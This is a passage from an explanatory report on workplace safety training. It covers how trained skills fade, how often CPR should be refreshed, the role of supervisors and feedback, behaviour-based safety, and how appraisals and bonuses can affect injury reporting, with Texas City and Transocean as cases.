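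The effects of training may well fade fastest at the start. *The Effect of “Online–Simulation–Bedside” Three-Step Teaching Method in Team Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills* cites a study of 205 medical students trained in resuscitation, who on average retained 90 per cent after one month, 74 per cent after 18 months, 62 per cent after 30 months and 61 per cent after 42 months. If they started at 100 per cent, they lost ten points in the first month, about one point a month until month 30, and one point in the following year. The study compared different students rather than following the same ones, so differences between year groups may explain some of this pattern. Knowledge can level off sooner. In *Traditional versus blended CPR training program*, people's knowledge of resuscitation fell slightly in the first six months and then held steady until month 12.

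Time since training explained only about 14 per cent of the differences between studies of accuracy. Accuracy also fell faster on laboratory tasks than on real-world tasks, by 0.11 standard deviations a month, and a third of the accuracy results came from laboratory tasks. The average loss of 0.08 a month is therefore probably higher than the loss in a real job.

Other features of the data could make the loss look too small. In 378 of Tatel's 1,352 comparisons, people performed better after the gap than at the end of training, and in 122 of these the gap was longer than a week. Since people seldom improve without practice, Tatel suspects that some had practised in the meantime, while others relearned the task during the test. If a golfer misses the first putt badly and then sinks the next nine, the average of all ten hides most of the loss. That loss matters in an emergency, when the first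 attempt may be the only one that counts.

### The 1998 estimate and the "92 per cent" figure

Arthur and colleagues produced the best-known earlier estimate, which covers both mental and physical tasks. Their abstract gives a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without use, but their table of results gives 1.28, an average from only three data points covering 275 people. A loss of 1.4 would put the average person at about the 8th percentile of people who had just finished training, and a loss of 1.28 at about the 10th.

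The paper also states that, after more than a year, the average participant was performing at "less than 92%" of their earlier level, which makes this large loss sound trivial. The blog post *Forgetting* quotes the sentence as the paper's "big takeaway", but it is almost certainly a slip. The number probably comes from the bell curve, on which about 92 per cent of people score higher than someone who is 1.4 standard deviations below the average. If so, the sentence would mean that the average participant had fallen below about 92 per cent of newly trained people.

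Converting an effect size into a share of earlier performance requires the mean and standard deviation of the scores. Suppose workers average 80 out of 100 on a test of the shutdown procedure just after the course. If the standard deviation is 5, a loss of 1.4 standard deviations lowers their average to 73, or 91 per cent of their earlier score. If it is 20, the same loss lowers their average to 52, or 65 per cent.

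The average loss that Arthur and colleagues report also doesn't rise steadily over time. It was 1.01 after one to seven days, 0.65 after one to three months and 1.39 after three to six months. A single group of learners wouldn't recover a skill and then lose it again, so this pattern probably arises because researchers used different tasks for different intervals.

To see how much the choice of tasks mattered, Tatel repeated the 1998 analysis using only studies of physical skills from the same period. The loss in accuracy within a week was 0.13 standard deviations, smaller than in the original analysis. Tatel suggests that the original figure was so high partly because some studies had asked people to memorise nonsense syllables. For gaps of six months to a year, losses were similar in the two analyses, at 1.03 in the original and 1.12 in the repeat. A loss of about one standard deviation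 by then is a reasonable starting point for planning, though the repeat had only six data points in that range.

### Which skills fade first

In the 1998 meta-analysis, performance faded more on mental tasks (an average loss of 1.15) than on physical ones (0.75). *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* pooled 111 effects from research relevant to organisations and found a similar pattern. Performance faded most on tasks with moderate mental demands and few physical ones, and least on physically demanding tasks that needed little thought. The overall loss was 0.38, well below the 0.95 in the 1998 meta-analysis. For gaps longer than a day, the average loss ranged from 0.24 to 0.84 but did not rise steadily as the gap lengthened.

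The evidence is less clear on whether fixed sequences, such as the emergency shutdown, fade faster than continuous activities, such as steering. Earlier research suggested that they do, but Arthur and colleagues found the opposite, with average losses of 0.71 for fixed sequences and 1.04 for continuous activities. They thought the mix of tasks explained this, because most of the continuous activities in their data were mental. The organisational meta-analysis considered several factors together and found more decay in fixed sequences. Tatel found the same for mixed measures, but no difference for accuracy.

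Individual experiments give some reason to worry about the shutdown. Gawron (2019), in *The Doing*, reviews a 1972 study of simulated space flight in which people performed procedures much worse after one month without practice, while their continuous control of the craft declined only moderately until three months had passed. In another study Gawron describes, private and commercial pilots on test flights earned their highest grades on preflight checks and take-off, which they practised most, and their lowest on things they seldom did, such as recovering from a stall. A preflight check is also a fixed procedure, so how often people use a skill may matter more than its type.

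The place where people use the skill may matter as well. In the 1998 meta-analysis, the average loss was 0.94 when researchers tested people under the same conditions as in training and 2.07 when they changed the conditions. The second figure comes from only four data points covering 98 people. Still, a plant that teaches the shutdown in a classroom would be wise to test people on it in the control room.

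### How often do people need to practise resuscitation?

Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) is a useful test case because the procedure is standard, a manikin can measure each chest compression, and most people who learn it rarely get to practise it in a real emergency. In *Long-term Effect of Face-to-Face vs Virtual Reality Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation (CPR) Training*, only 3 of 188 participants witnessed a cardiac arrest outside work in the six months after the study.

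*Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills according to training frequency* (Silva, Couto and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which medical students practised every three or six months on a simulator that gave feedback. The average overall score rose from 86 per cent at the start to 96 per cent with three-month intervals and 95 per cent with six-month intervals. The researchers found no difference between the intervals and concluded that practising every six months may be enough.

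The scores for compression depth are less conclusive. They averaged 60 per cent at the start, 83 per cent for the three-month interval and 75 per cent for the six-month one. The margins of error overlap, so the eight-point gap could be due to chance or could be a real advantage that the trial was too small to confirm. Compressions that are too shallow move too little blood, so a hospital might reasonably choose the shorter interval until a larger trial settles the question.

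Research on resuscitating children tends to favour more frequent practice. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of retraining for healthcare staff, found no agreement on the best interval. Studies with sessions at least once a month generally reported improvement, while those with longer gaps reported mixed results or a decline. Even two minutes of practice a month showed some promise. However, frequent sessions cost more and can lead many people to drop out. Good scores on a manikin also do not prove that more patients survive.

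People who practise more often usually also practise more in total, which makes it hard to tell whether the frequency or the total amount helps. *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019) describes a trial that randomly assigned people to train every 1, 3, 6 or 12 months over a year. This design suits a hospital choosing a timetable, but the monthly group had far more sessions than the yearly one. *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* describes a trial that separated the two by giving 475 nursing students four sessions each and varying only the spacing, from daily to quarterly.

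### Do attitudes and teamwork fade too?

There is much less evidence on attitudes and teamwork. Tatel's definition of a skill excludes both, and Arthur and colleagues listed the decay of team skills among the subjects that needed more research. The study of three-step teaching followed up teamwork in nursing interns who had learned resuscitation as a team. On the 30th day of clinical practice, their teamwork scores were still significantly higher than before the training but slightly lower than on the day after it. A month is too short to show whether the scores would keep falling.

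The longer studies of culture and CRM training do not show how quickly the effects fade either. Clarke and Flitcroft found that voluntary safety activity rose, which looks like the opposite of fading, but the same people did not necessarily answer each survey. The US Navy's pilots repeated their CRM course every year, and nobody recorded how long ago the ship's officers had taken theirs. To measure fading, researchers would have to test the same people just after training and several times over the next year or two, with no further training in between.

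Attitudes may not fade at a steady rate. People forget a shutdown sequence because nothing reminds them of it, but they change their minds about speaking up because of what happens when they try. Suppose that half of a plant's crews have a supervisor who welcomes challenges and the other half have one who snaps at anyone who raises a concern. After a few months, the first group may speak up as often as they did just after the course, and the second group hardly at all. The plant's average would have fallen by about half, and a researcher might conclude that half the effect of training disappears in that time. Yet this would describe neither group, and repeating the course would do little for the crews with the bad-tempered supervisor.

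### Working out a refresher interval

For a skill that does fade with time, an organisation can estimate when people will need a refresher if it knows how well they perform at the end of training, how quickly they lose the skill and the lowest standard it will accept. The study of three-step teaching cites research that set the minimum for resuscitation at 70 per cent of the original skill and recommended retraining after 18 to 24 months. The 205 medical students retained 74 per cent at 18 months and were losing about one point a month, so they would reach 70 per cent at about 22 months, within the recommended range.

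A serious weakness of this method is that it uses the average. By the time the average score has fallen to the minimum, about half the students are below it. The average can also be fairly good while the pass rate is very low, if passing means getting several things right. Tatel cites a study in which only 5 per cent of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in it.

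The choice between protecting the average and protecting nearly everyone makes a big difference to the interval. With Tatel's rate for accuracy, the number of months before a refresher is

*t* = (*L* − 0.25) / 0.08

where *L* is the fall in the average that the organisation will accept, in standard deviations. Suppose that workers at the chemical plant average 85 on the shutdown test at the end of the course, with a standard deviation of 8, and that anyone below 70 is unsafe. The average can fall by 15 points, or 1.88 standard deviations, before it reaches 70. This takes about 20 months.

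If the plant wants 90 per cent of its workers to stay above 70, the average must not fall below about 80, because on a bell curve 90 per cent of people score above a point 1.28 standard deviations below the average. The average can then fall by only 0.59 standard deviations, so the workers need a refresher after about four months. These results depend on a rough average rate of fading and assume the spread of scores stays the same, so the plant should use them to decide when to start testing people rather than as a fixed timetable.

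More initial practice can lengthen the interval. If the course raised the average to 90 instead of 85, and people then lost the skill at the same rate, the plant could wait about a year rather than four months. Gawron describes a study of simulated space missions in which people who had 60 practice runs lost twice as much as those who had 120. Arthur and colleagues found little benefit from extra practice after people became proficient, but few of their studies reported how much of it people had done, and the amounts varied little.

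Many organisations avoid these calculations by holding a refresher every year. A yearly date is easy to schedule and check, but it may come too late for the emergency shutdown. With the original average of 85, about 3 per cent of workers would be below 70 at the end of the course. A year later the average would be about 75, and a quarter of workers would be below 70.

Short tests between courses are a cheap way to deal with this. In Tatel's data, accuracy fell more slowly, by 0.06 standard deviations a month, when people had occasional chances to perform the task, and an earlier test counted as one. There was no clear benefit for speed. The plant could ask each worker to walk through the shutdown every three or four months and give more practice only to those who make mistakes.

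That extra practice need not take long, because people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. A 1972 review that Gawron quotes found that they typically needed fewer than half as many practice runs. In another study, commercial pilots whose skills had slipped needed only 25 minutes of instruction on the ground and an hour and a half in the air. But when the US Army tested refresher training in the 1970s, soldiers improved on some tasks and not on others.

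A yearly refresher is also a poor fit for everyday tasks. Maintenance workers who isolate machines every week already get far more practice than a course could give them, so if they have stopped fitting the padlock, the cause is probably erosion rather than a lost skill. They need training when the equipment or procedure changes, which can happen at any time of year.

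## What keeps trained behaviour going once people are back at work?

Workers can lose safe habits quickly when feedback stops. Komaki, Barwick and Scott (1978), in *A behavioral approach to occupational safety*, observed workers in two departments of a food factory over 25 weeks. At first, the workers followed safe practices 70 per cent of the time in one department and 78 per cent in the other. The researchers then explained the safe practices, showed what they looked like, and frequently posted each department's score. Scores rose to 96 and 99 per cent. When the feedback stopped, they fell to 71 and 72 per cent.

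The programme started in one department before the other, and safe acts increased in each department once it began there. This timing makes an outside cause unlikely. Safe acts also fell after the feedback stopped, which makes a coincidence even less likely.

The whole study took less than six months, so the workers are very unlikely to have forgotten how to do the tasks, and the decline was erosion rather than skill decay. The observers must have kept counting safe acts after the feedback stopped, since there are final scores, so their presence alone did not keep people careful. But the workers had received the explanation and the feedback together, so the study can't show whether feedback alone would have worked.

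The company later ran the programme itself, and its injury rate kept falling. ISHN's *Organizational systems*, an article in a trade magazine, calls the experiment the birth of behaviour-based safety. In such programmes, observers record safe and unsafe acts, and workers get feedback on the results.

### Training with and without feedback

Komaki, Heinzmann and Lawson (1980), in *Effect of Training and Feedback*, set out to measure the effects of training and feedback separately. Training alone improved performance, and training with feedback improved it further, according to Cohen and Jensen (1984) in *Measuring the Effectiveness of an Industrial Lift Truck Safety Training Program*.

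Cohen and Jensen made a similar comparison in a Californian warehouse. They randomly assigned 36 lift-truck drivers to three groups of 12. One group had five short training sessions, another had the same sessions followed by daily feedback, and the third waited for its training. Observers who did not know which group each driver was in scored 14 acts, such as slowing down at blind intersections. The table shows the percentage of observed acts that drivers performed incorrectly.

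| Group | Before training | After the first two groups' training | After all three groups' training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 33% | 27% | 26% |
| Training and feedback | 35% | 27% | 25% |
| Trained last | 34% | 32% | 23% |

Feedback added little here. Drivers who received both training and feedback improved by eight percentage points, and those who received only training improved by six. With so few drivers, this difference could easily be due to chance.

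The drivers' colleagues seem to have mattered more. While a third of the regular drivers were still untrained, the observers noticed that trained drivers were becoming lax about some of the new practices when they met untrained ones, especially signalling and giving way at intersections. A driver who gives way to people who never do the same loses time and gets little in return. The last group to be trained received no feedback but made the fewest errors after training, perhaps because its members could copy colleagues who already drove correctly.

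The improvement also lasted, with drivers performing 19 per cent of the acts incorrectly three months after the feedback ended. In a second warehouse, where all 48 drivers received training and feedback together, errors fell from 23 per cent before the training to 7 per cent three months after the first post-training observations. Neither warehouse had an untrained group by then, so other changes may have contributed.

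It is not obvious why the gains lasted in the warehouses but vanished in the food factory. Cohen and Jensen credit practice, new group norms and continued support from management. The warehouse trainer was also one of the drivers' supervisors and stayed when the researchers left, whereas in the food factory the research team gave the feedback.

### Why shortcuts survive

*The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (Zohar and Luria, 2003) explains why workers need encouragement from others to work safely, even though they have an obvious interest in not getting hurt. It compares what workers experience when they work safely with what they experience when they don't.

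Suppose a maintenance worker at the chemical plant isolates a machine 200 times a year, and fitting the padlock takes three minutes each time. Skipping it every time saves him ten hours a year, and he notices the saving at once. If each omission carries a 1 in 20,000 chance of injury, his chance of being hurt in a year is about 1 per cent, so about 99 in 100 workers who skip the padlock all year will have no accident to change their minds. Yet if all 200 maintenance workers skipped it, the plant could expect two injuries a year.

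Fitting the padlock, though, has no benefit that he can see. On any given day it probably prevents no injury, and if it does, he will never know. Each time he skips it and nobody gets hurt, skipping it again seems more reasonable, whatever he learned on the course.

Zohar and Erev (2007), in *On the difficulty of promoting workers' safety behaviour*, say that people tend to give too little weight to outcomes that are delayed, rare or borne by others. Giving too little weight to outcomes borne by others is consistent with the weaker effects of training meant to protect patients or customers.

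Other people's reactions can encourage either the safe method or the shortcut because, like the time a shortcut saves, they are immediate. If the crew stands around waiting while one man looks for his padlock, he may feel foolish for following the rule. A supervisor can make the safe method immediately rewarding by thanking him for it, and can discourage the shortcut by sending him back when he forgets the padlock. Zohar and Luria think a supervisor's attention and recognition are particularly powerful. A supervisor is also present on most days, whereas a trainer or researcher eventually leaves.

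### Changing what supervisors talk about

If supervisors have this much influence, an organisation might improve workers' behaviour without retraining them. In *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, Zohar (2002) tested this in a metal-processing plant, with 18 work groups in the programme and 18 as controls.

In Zohar's programme, interviewers repeatedly asked workers about their latest conversation with their supervisor. Each week, the supervisors learned how many of these conversations had dealt with safety. Their own managers saw the same figures and used them to make clear that safety had priority over speed and schedules. The share of conversations about safety rose from 9 per cent to an average of 58 per cent. Minor injuries fell, more workers wore earplugs, and safety climate scores improved, while the control groups did not change. Zohar also trained the managers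 to do occasional interviews themselves after the programme, so that the supervisors would keep getting feedback.

Zohar and Luria then tried a similar method in an oil refinery and two food factories, with 556 workers and 49 supervisors in total. They observed each site for two months before the programme, three months during it and four months afterwards. Workers filled in short forms about recent exchanges with their supervisor, and observers recorded a few kinds of unsafe act chosen for each site, such as crossing outside marked paths. Every two weeks, managers told each supervisor how he compared with the others and set him a goal for the next two weeks.

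In the oil refinery's refining section, the share of exchanges about safety rose from about 35 per cent to 50 per cent during the programme and to 70 per cent during the follow-up. Unsafe acts fell from about 20 per cent to almost none. In the factory that made pasta and baked goods, safety talk rose from 54 to 68 per cent and unsafe acts fell from 16 per cent to almost none. In the dairy factory, safety talk rose from 15 to nearly 50 per cent, but workers still behaved unsafely about 30 per cent of the time at the end.

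These three studies had no control groups and did not measure injuries. Zohar and Luria emphasise that unsafe acts fell as safety talk increased, with correlations between −0.57 and −0.91. However, any two things that change steadily over the same months will be strongly correlated, even if neither affects the other.

Similar amounts of safety talk also went with different behaviour at different sites. When about half of the exchanges dealt with safety, unsafe acts had almost disappeared in the refining section, but many remained in the dairy factory. Zohar and Luria suggest that the dairy's managers put less pressure on supervisors and that its supervisors had little or no safety training. They had also asked these supervisors to improve quality as well as safety.

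### A randomised test

A later study gives better evidence that the supervisors caused the change. Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, randomly assigned 26 supervisors at a heavy manufacturing company to receive feedback or serve as controls. One supervisor chosen for feedback was about to retire and refused, so another took his place.

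Supervisors in the feedback group had two private sessions, six weeks apart, each lasting 30 to 45 minutes. Graduate students with about an hour's training showed them how important their workers thought safety, speed and teamwork were to them, and asked them to set their own targets. On a scale from 1 to 3, the workers' ratings for safety rose from 1.84 to 2.78, while their ratings for speed fell from 2.27 to 1.41. Ratings of the control supervisors changed much less.

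Two outside safety consultants, who did not know which supervisors had received feedback, inspected every team's work area. They rated from 1 to 10 how well each team controlled hazards such as fire risks and hand-held equipment. The average rose from 6.01 to 7.79 in the feedback group and went from 6.23 to 6.09 in the control group. Workers' reports of their own safety behaviour improved in both groups, by 0.39 points out of 5 with feedback and 0.18 without.

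The inspections are the most persuasive part of this study because workers could not raise the scores just by giving the right answers. But some of the published average ratings for teamwork messages are below 1, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1. The researchers also did not measure output, so we don't know whether the improvement came with slower production.

Zohar and Polachek took their final measurements only six to eight weeks after the programme ended. They had planned another round a year later but cancelled it when the company changed owners. Supervisors have production targets of their own, so their new way of talking could fade just as a worker's use of the padlock does. In the refinery and food factories, safety talk held steady or kept rising after the feedback stopped, which Zohar and Luria attribute to managers having made safety part of the supervisor's job.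 The longest follow-up at those sites was four months.

Few other researchers have run such experiments. Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn (2018), in *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, found only a handful of them, which focused on how supervisors deal with employees. Zohar worked on all the supervisor studies described here, so results from unrelated teams would be particularly useful.

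A supervisor-based programme may also suit some workplaces better than others. *The effect of workers' visibility on effectiveness of intervention programs* suggests that a plant's layout affects how much incentive supervisors have to talk to workers about safety. At the chemical plant, a supervisor whose office is across the yard may rarely see an isolation, let alone comment on one.

Supervisors also limit what senior managers can achieve with a company-wide safety campaign, which will probably do little for a crew whose supervisor ignores it. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *Multilevel model of safety climate*, found that the climate of a whole company was related to workers' behaviour only through the climate in their own work group. Climate differed between groups in the same company because supervisors had discretion over how to apply its policies.

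### Support from supervisors and colleagues

Research on other kinds of training also links support at work to transfer. Blume, Ford and colleagues (2010) pooled 89 studies and found that people used more of what they had learned when their work environment was supportive. They found a stronger link when the same people reported both the support they received and their use of the training in the same survey.

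This happens because a person's mood or general opinion of the employer affects both answers. Someone who is fed up with the company may give low marks to his supervisor and to his own use of the training, while a contented colleague gives high marks to both. If mood accounts for a share *m* of the variation in each answer and is unrelated to actual support or transfer, then

correlation in the survey = (1 − *m*) × true correlation + *m*

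With a true correlation of 0.2 and an *m* of 0.15, the survey would give a correlation of 0.32. Even if support were unrelated to transfer, it would give 0.15. Asking employees about support and having someone else observe their behaviour removes this problem.

In *Workplace Climate and Peer Support as Determinants of Training Transfer*, Martin compared supervisors' ratings of trainees before and after a course. Trainees improved more if they worked in a division with a better climate or had more support from colleagues. Those with supportive colleagues in a poor climate improved as much as those in a good climate. This suggests that a few helpful colleagues can partly make up for an unhelpful organisation, but the study covered only one company, and a supervisor's rating can reflect how well the supervisor and trainee get on.

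Newer reviews broadly agree that support matters. QIC-WD's *Training Transfer* (2022), a summary for people who manage child welfare staff, lists several things that improve transfer by motivating trainees, including support from supervisors, colleagues and the organisation, coaching and feedback, and fear of a supervisor's disapproval. Fear may be enough to make people padlock a switch, but it seems a poor way to encourage them to challenge their supervisor.

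People also need chances to use what they learned, which Grossman and Salas list as an important feature of the work environment. A new employee may wait months for a good reason to challenge a decision. Supervisors can create chances to speak up by asking for concerns before each job, much as the veterans' hospitals did with briefings before operations. In ASIS International's *Designing Safety Training That Sticks*, Tristan Casey, chief scientist at a safety firm, recommends that supervisors also talk to each person after a course about what they learned. This would cost little, though the advice comes from someone who works in the industry.

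### The dispute over behaviour-based safety

The psychologist E. Scott Geller, a leading advocate of behaviour-based safety, presents it as a way for workers to take control of their own safety. His *Behavior-based safety in industry* (2001) contrasts this with the traditional approach, in which managers give and enforce orders. Critics, including trade unions, argue that in practice behaviour-based safety blames workers for dangers that only managers can remove.

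The criticism has some basis in the theory. According to *Effective Components of Behavioural Interventions Aiming to Reduce Injury within the Workplace* (2023), a review of earlier reviews, behaviour-based safety treats unsafe behaviour as the main cause of injuries, but accidents commonly result from a mixture of causes, including poor engineering and badly run safety systems. If a worker loses a finger in an unguarded machine, an investigator who looks only at behaviour will ask why he put his hand there, when it may be more useful to ask why the machine had no guard.

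In Cohen and Jensen's study, a design fault looked like bad behaviour. Drivers in the first warehouse were supposed to drive in reverse in certain situations, but they did this wrongly 49 per cent of the time before the training and 51 per cent at the end. When asked why, they said that reversing their propane-powered trucks made them breathe the exhaust fumes. More feedback would not have removed the fumes. In the second warehouse, which had battery-powered trucks, errors in reversing fell from 17 to 3 per cent, though the warehouses differed in other ways too.

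The dairy factory had a similar problem with doors. Workers with carts or forklifts had to stop to open each door and stop again to close it, so many jammed the doors open. This unsafe act improved least. Automatic doors might have helped more than conversations could. The Behavioural Insights Team's *EAST for Safety* (2019) recommends making the safe action the default wherever possible and reducing the effort it takes.

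Advocates can reply that a company using the method can still fix its equipment. *Implementing Behavior Based Safety*, a guide on a consultant's website, acknowledges that managers often design work or rewards in ways that encourage unsafe practices. Observers can help find such problems by asking people why they took a shortcut and passing the answer to someone with the authority to act on it. But this has to be a deliberate part of the programme. Cohen and Jensen, for instance, chose only acts that training could correct without changes to equipment or jobs, so a hazard that needed a new machine would not have been on their list.

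Another objection is that checklists favour acts that are easy to see. An observer can count gloves and goggles in a few minutes but will not notice a corroded pipe or a faulty alarm. Zohar and Luria make this criticism of programmes aimed at individual workers, saying that such programmes may neglect large hazards and less obvious unsafe practices. They argue that supervisors can respond to whatever comes up during a shift. This is plausible, but their own observers used checklists of at most seven acts, so the studies do not show that supervisors paid more attention to less visible hazards.

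People can also come to treat observation as a quota to fill. Suppose the chemical plant requires each of its 200 maintenance workers to hand in five observation cards a month. Managers will receive 1,000 cards, but a busy worker can fill in all five over lunch, and few people want to report a colleague. The cards may then show 98 per cent safe behaviour regardless of how people work. A supervisor with a target for safety conversations could meet it by adding "and be careful" to every instruction. The temptation to meet targets in these ways grows if pay or a formal appraisal depends on the numbers.

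A plant can guard against this by having a few trained observers make their own visits at random times. If the cards show 98 per cent and the observers find 75 per cent, managers should stop relying on the cards. The plant can also ask workers about their supervisor's messages. Zohar and Polachek asked workers whether the supervisor had made them feel that he cared about their safety. A supervisor would find it harder to give that impression with a stock phrase.

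The evidence that behavioural programmes prevent injuries is weaker than the evidence that they change the acts on a checklist. *Effective Components of Behavioural Interventions Aiming to Reduce Injury within the Workplace* covered 19 reviews. Of these, 11 found some evidence of fewer injuries or accidents, but 10 described their evidence as weak in quality or quantity. 10 concluded that programmes work better when they combine several measures. The reviews covered training and other methods as well as behaviour-based safety, so they can't show whether any one programme works.

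*The role of managerial commitment in Behavior Based Safety*, a study of construction sites, found that improvement was more closely related to management's commitment than to the other two factors it measured, the quality of goal-setting and the performance of the people running the programme. Managers may also become more committed when a programme is going well, so the link could run in both directions. But an observer who reports the same broken guard every week will probably stop if nobody repairs it.

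## Does putting safety into performance appraisals help?

A performance appraisal is a regular review in which a manager discusses an employee's work and sets goals for the next period. Many employers also use it to decide pay and promotion. If the chemical plant adds isolation to its appraisals, the maintenance workers learn that it still counts after the course. A supervisor who has to comment on each worker's isolations has a reason to go and watch some. A worker who keeps skipping the padlock may get a smaller pay rise.

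The main drawback of an annual appraisal is that the feedback comes late and only once a year. In the food factory, safe habits disappeared soon after the frequent feedback stopped. A worker who leaves a padlock off in February may not hear about it until December, in a single conversation that has to cover about 200 isolations. Appraisal will probably help most if it changes what supervisors notice and say during the rest of the year.

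### The appraisal form in the IOSH programme

Clarke and Flitcroft made a yearly health and safety appraisal the first step in their programme for ten companies. Before the interview, the employee describes how he does his main duties safely, which parts of the job he finds hardest, and what training would help. He also scores himself from 1 to 10 on seven points, including wearing the right protective equipment, identifying hazards, knowing what to do in a fire drill and keeping his workspace tidy. In the interview, he and the appraiser discuss these scores, agree on training and specific goals for the coming year, and then sign the form.

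This is a sensible way to find out what training people need. It is less useful for checking whether they apply it, because the form has no space to record what the appraiser has seen the employee do. None of the seven points covers raising a concern or stopping an unsafe job.

The form also doesn't mention pay, which may be an advantage. A worker who is bad at spotting hazards can give himself a 3 and ask for help, but this would be unwise if the score affected his bonus. An employer that wants honest answers about weaknesses may therefore need to discuss them separately from pay.

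Clarke and Flitcroft did not investigate how much each part of the programme contributed to its modest results, so the effect of the appraisals is unknown. They had planned to observe employees' behaviour but dropped the idea because they and the companies could not identify suitable acts that reflected everything the programme covered. A manager appraising a year of someone's safety conduct faces the same difficulty. Employees said the main obstacle to taking part was the continuing pressure to get the job done.

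### Why rewards for output can reduce care

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of pressure in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). They considered jobs in which an easily measured task competes with a hard-to-measure one for the worker's time and attention. In such jobs, a strong reward for the measurable task draws effort away from the other.

Suppose a repair at the chemical plant takes 45 minutes, and isolating and checking the machine takes another 15. In an eight-hour shift, a worker who does the checks completes 8 repairs, while one who skips them has time for 10 or 11. On a fixed wage, both earn the same. If the plant pays a bonus of £6 per repair, the careful worker averages £48 a shift in bonuses and the careless one £64.

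The plant could remove the difference by paying £2 for each set of checks, since 8 repairs at £8 also come to £64. But it would have to know whether the worker did the checks. If a supervisor sees only one isolation in 20, the plant would have to pay £40 for each correct one the supervisor sees. The worker's pay would then depend heavily on luck, and he would have a strong reason to be careful only when the supervisor was nearby.

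In Holmström and Milgrom's model, when two tasks compete for a worker's time, pay will motivate the worker to do both only if an extra hour on either earns the same. An employer that cannot measure care may therefore do better to pay a fixed wage, even if it can measure output perfectly, provided that people will do a reasonable amount of both tasks without a bonus. It can also divide the job, so that one person makes the repairs and another, on a fixed wage, checks that the equipment is isolated.

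Output and care don't always compete. A tidy workshop can be both faster and safer, and most workers have their own reasons for avoiding injury. Still, the argument gives employers reason to doubt that adding a line about safety to an appraisal full of production targets will be enough. If ratings still depend mainly on the number of repairs, giving that number less weight may do more for safety.

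### Paying for low injury counts

An employer might reward a safety result it can count, usually a low number of injuries. This gives people a reason to avoid injuries, but also to hide them.

If the plant pays each member of a 20-person crew £100 for a quarter without a recorded injury, a worker who reports a cut hand costs himself £100 and his colleagues £1,900. He may keep quiet without any of them saying a word. A crew that averages one minor injury a quarter and reports them all will still earn the bonus in about 37 per cent of quarters by chance. If it hides half its injuries, it will earn the bonus in about 61 per cent of quarters, the same as if it had halved the number of injuries. Managers can't tell from the count alone whether the crew is having fewer injuries or reporting fewer.

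The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, estimated from a survey that 25 per cent of US manufacturers had safety incentive programmes (*Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs*, 2012). Twenty-two per cent of manufacturers rewarded low injury rates and 14 per cent rewarded particular acts, so at least 11 per cent did both. More than half of manufacturers also tested workers for drugs or alcohol after an incident, which gives workers another reason not to report one.

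Experts and industry officials told the GAO that rewards for low injury rates might discourage reporting. The GAO found six studies of the effects of incentive programmes, but only two looked at reporting, and neither found a link. Two studies are too few to dismiss the concern, particularly since injuries that people hide are hard for researchers to find too. In 2018 the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, said that employers could reward low injury rates if they took steps to keep people reporting, such as also rewarding staff who identify hazards.

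### Texas City and Transocean

Even an accurate injury count can mislead managers about the risk of a disaster. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. A panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker examined safety at BP's five US refineries and reported in January 2007.

The Baker panel distinguished personal safety, which concerns accidents such as slips and falls, from process safety, which concerns fires, explosions and leaks. It found that BP had wrongly taken improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable. A refinery can reduce falls by putting up handrails while the equipment that prevents an explosion deteriorates. The panel still saw a use for incentives, and recommended tying part of refinery managers' and supervisors' pay to process safety goals.

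A bonus formula can reward executives for safety even in a year with a fatal disaster. In April 2010, an explosion on Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the drilling contractor Transocean, killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. A year later, the company told shareholders that 2010 had been the "best year in safety performance in our company's history" and awarded executives bonuses partly based on safety. After public criticism, the executives donated the safety part to a fund for the victims' families.

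The formula used the rate of recordable incidents and a measure of how severe incidents could have been. US companies usually calculate the first of these as

rate = recordable cases × 200,000 / hours worked

In a company whose staff work 36 million hours a year, nine deaths raise the injury rate by 0.05, the same as nine cuts that need stitches. A small drop in other injuries can offset that increase.

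Transocean's board did not have to follow the formula. It had withheld executives' bonuses for 2009 after four employees died. This discretion helps only if directors are willing to use it, which is more likely if they decide in advance which events will cancel the safety bonus. The two cases show that executives and managers can meet their safety targets while the worst risks go unmeasured, but neither proves that bonuses caused the explosion.

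### Rewarding reports and repairs

The alternative is to reward acts that make the plant safer, such as reporting or repairing a fault. Workers have more control over these acts than over whether somebody gets hurt, and the acts happen often enough for a manager to judge a year's work by them. Rewarding reports also encourages people to share bad news.

Under such rewards, a worker who needs ten reports by December can report ten flickering lights, while a colleague who spends a week tracing one faulty pressure valve has only one report to show. A manager with a target for closing faults may mark them as closed before anyone has fixed them. The plant could reduce both problems by judging reports by their seriousness rather than their number, and by having someone outside the department inspect a random sample of repairs. It should also appraise managers on whether they fix what workers report,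 because workers seldom control the repair budget.

One of the longest studies of safety rewards, *The Long-Term Effects of a Token Economy on Safety Performance in Open-Pit Mining* (Fox, Hopkins and Anger, 1987), followed two US mines that gave workers trading stamps to exchange for goods. Workers earned stamps for avoiding injuries that led to time off work, for belonging to a group without such injuries, and for safety suggestions that the mine adopted. They lost stamps if they or their group had an injury, or if they failed to report one. Lost-time injuries and days off work fell sharply and stayed lower for years.

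The penalty for failing to report may have helped to keep the injury count accurate, and an injury that keeps someone off work is harder to hide than a cut hand. But the mines introduced all these rules together, so the results can't show whether the rewards for suggestions, the rewards for injury-free months or the group rewards mattered most. The scheme also gave frequent rewards for specific things, which makes it quite different from a yearly appraisal.

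### How Microsoft put security into every review

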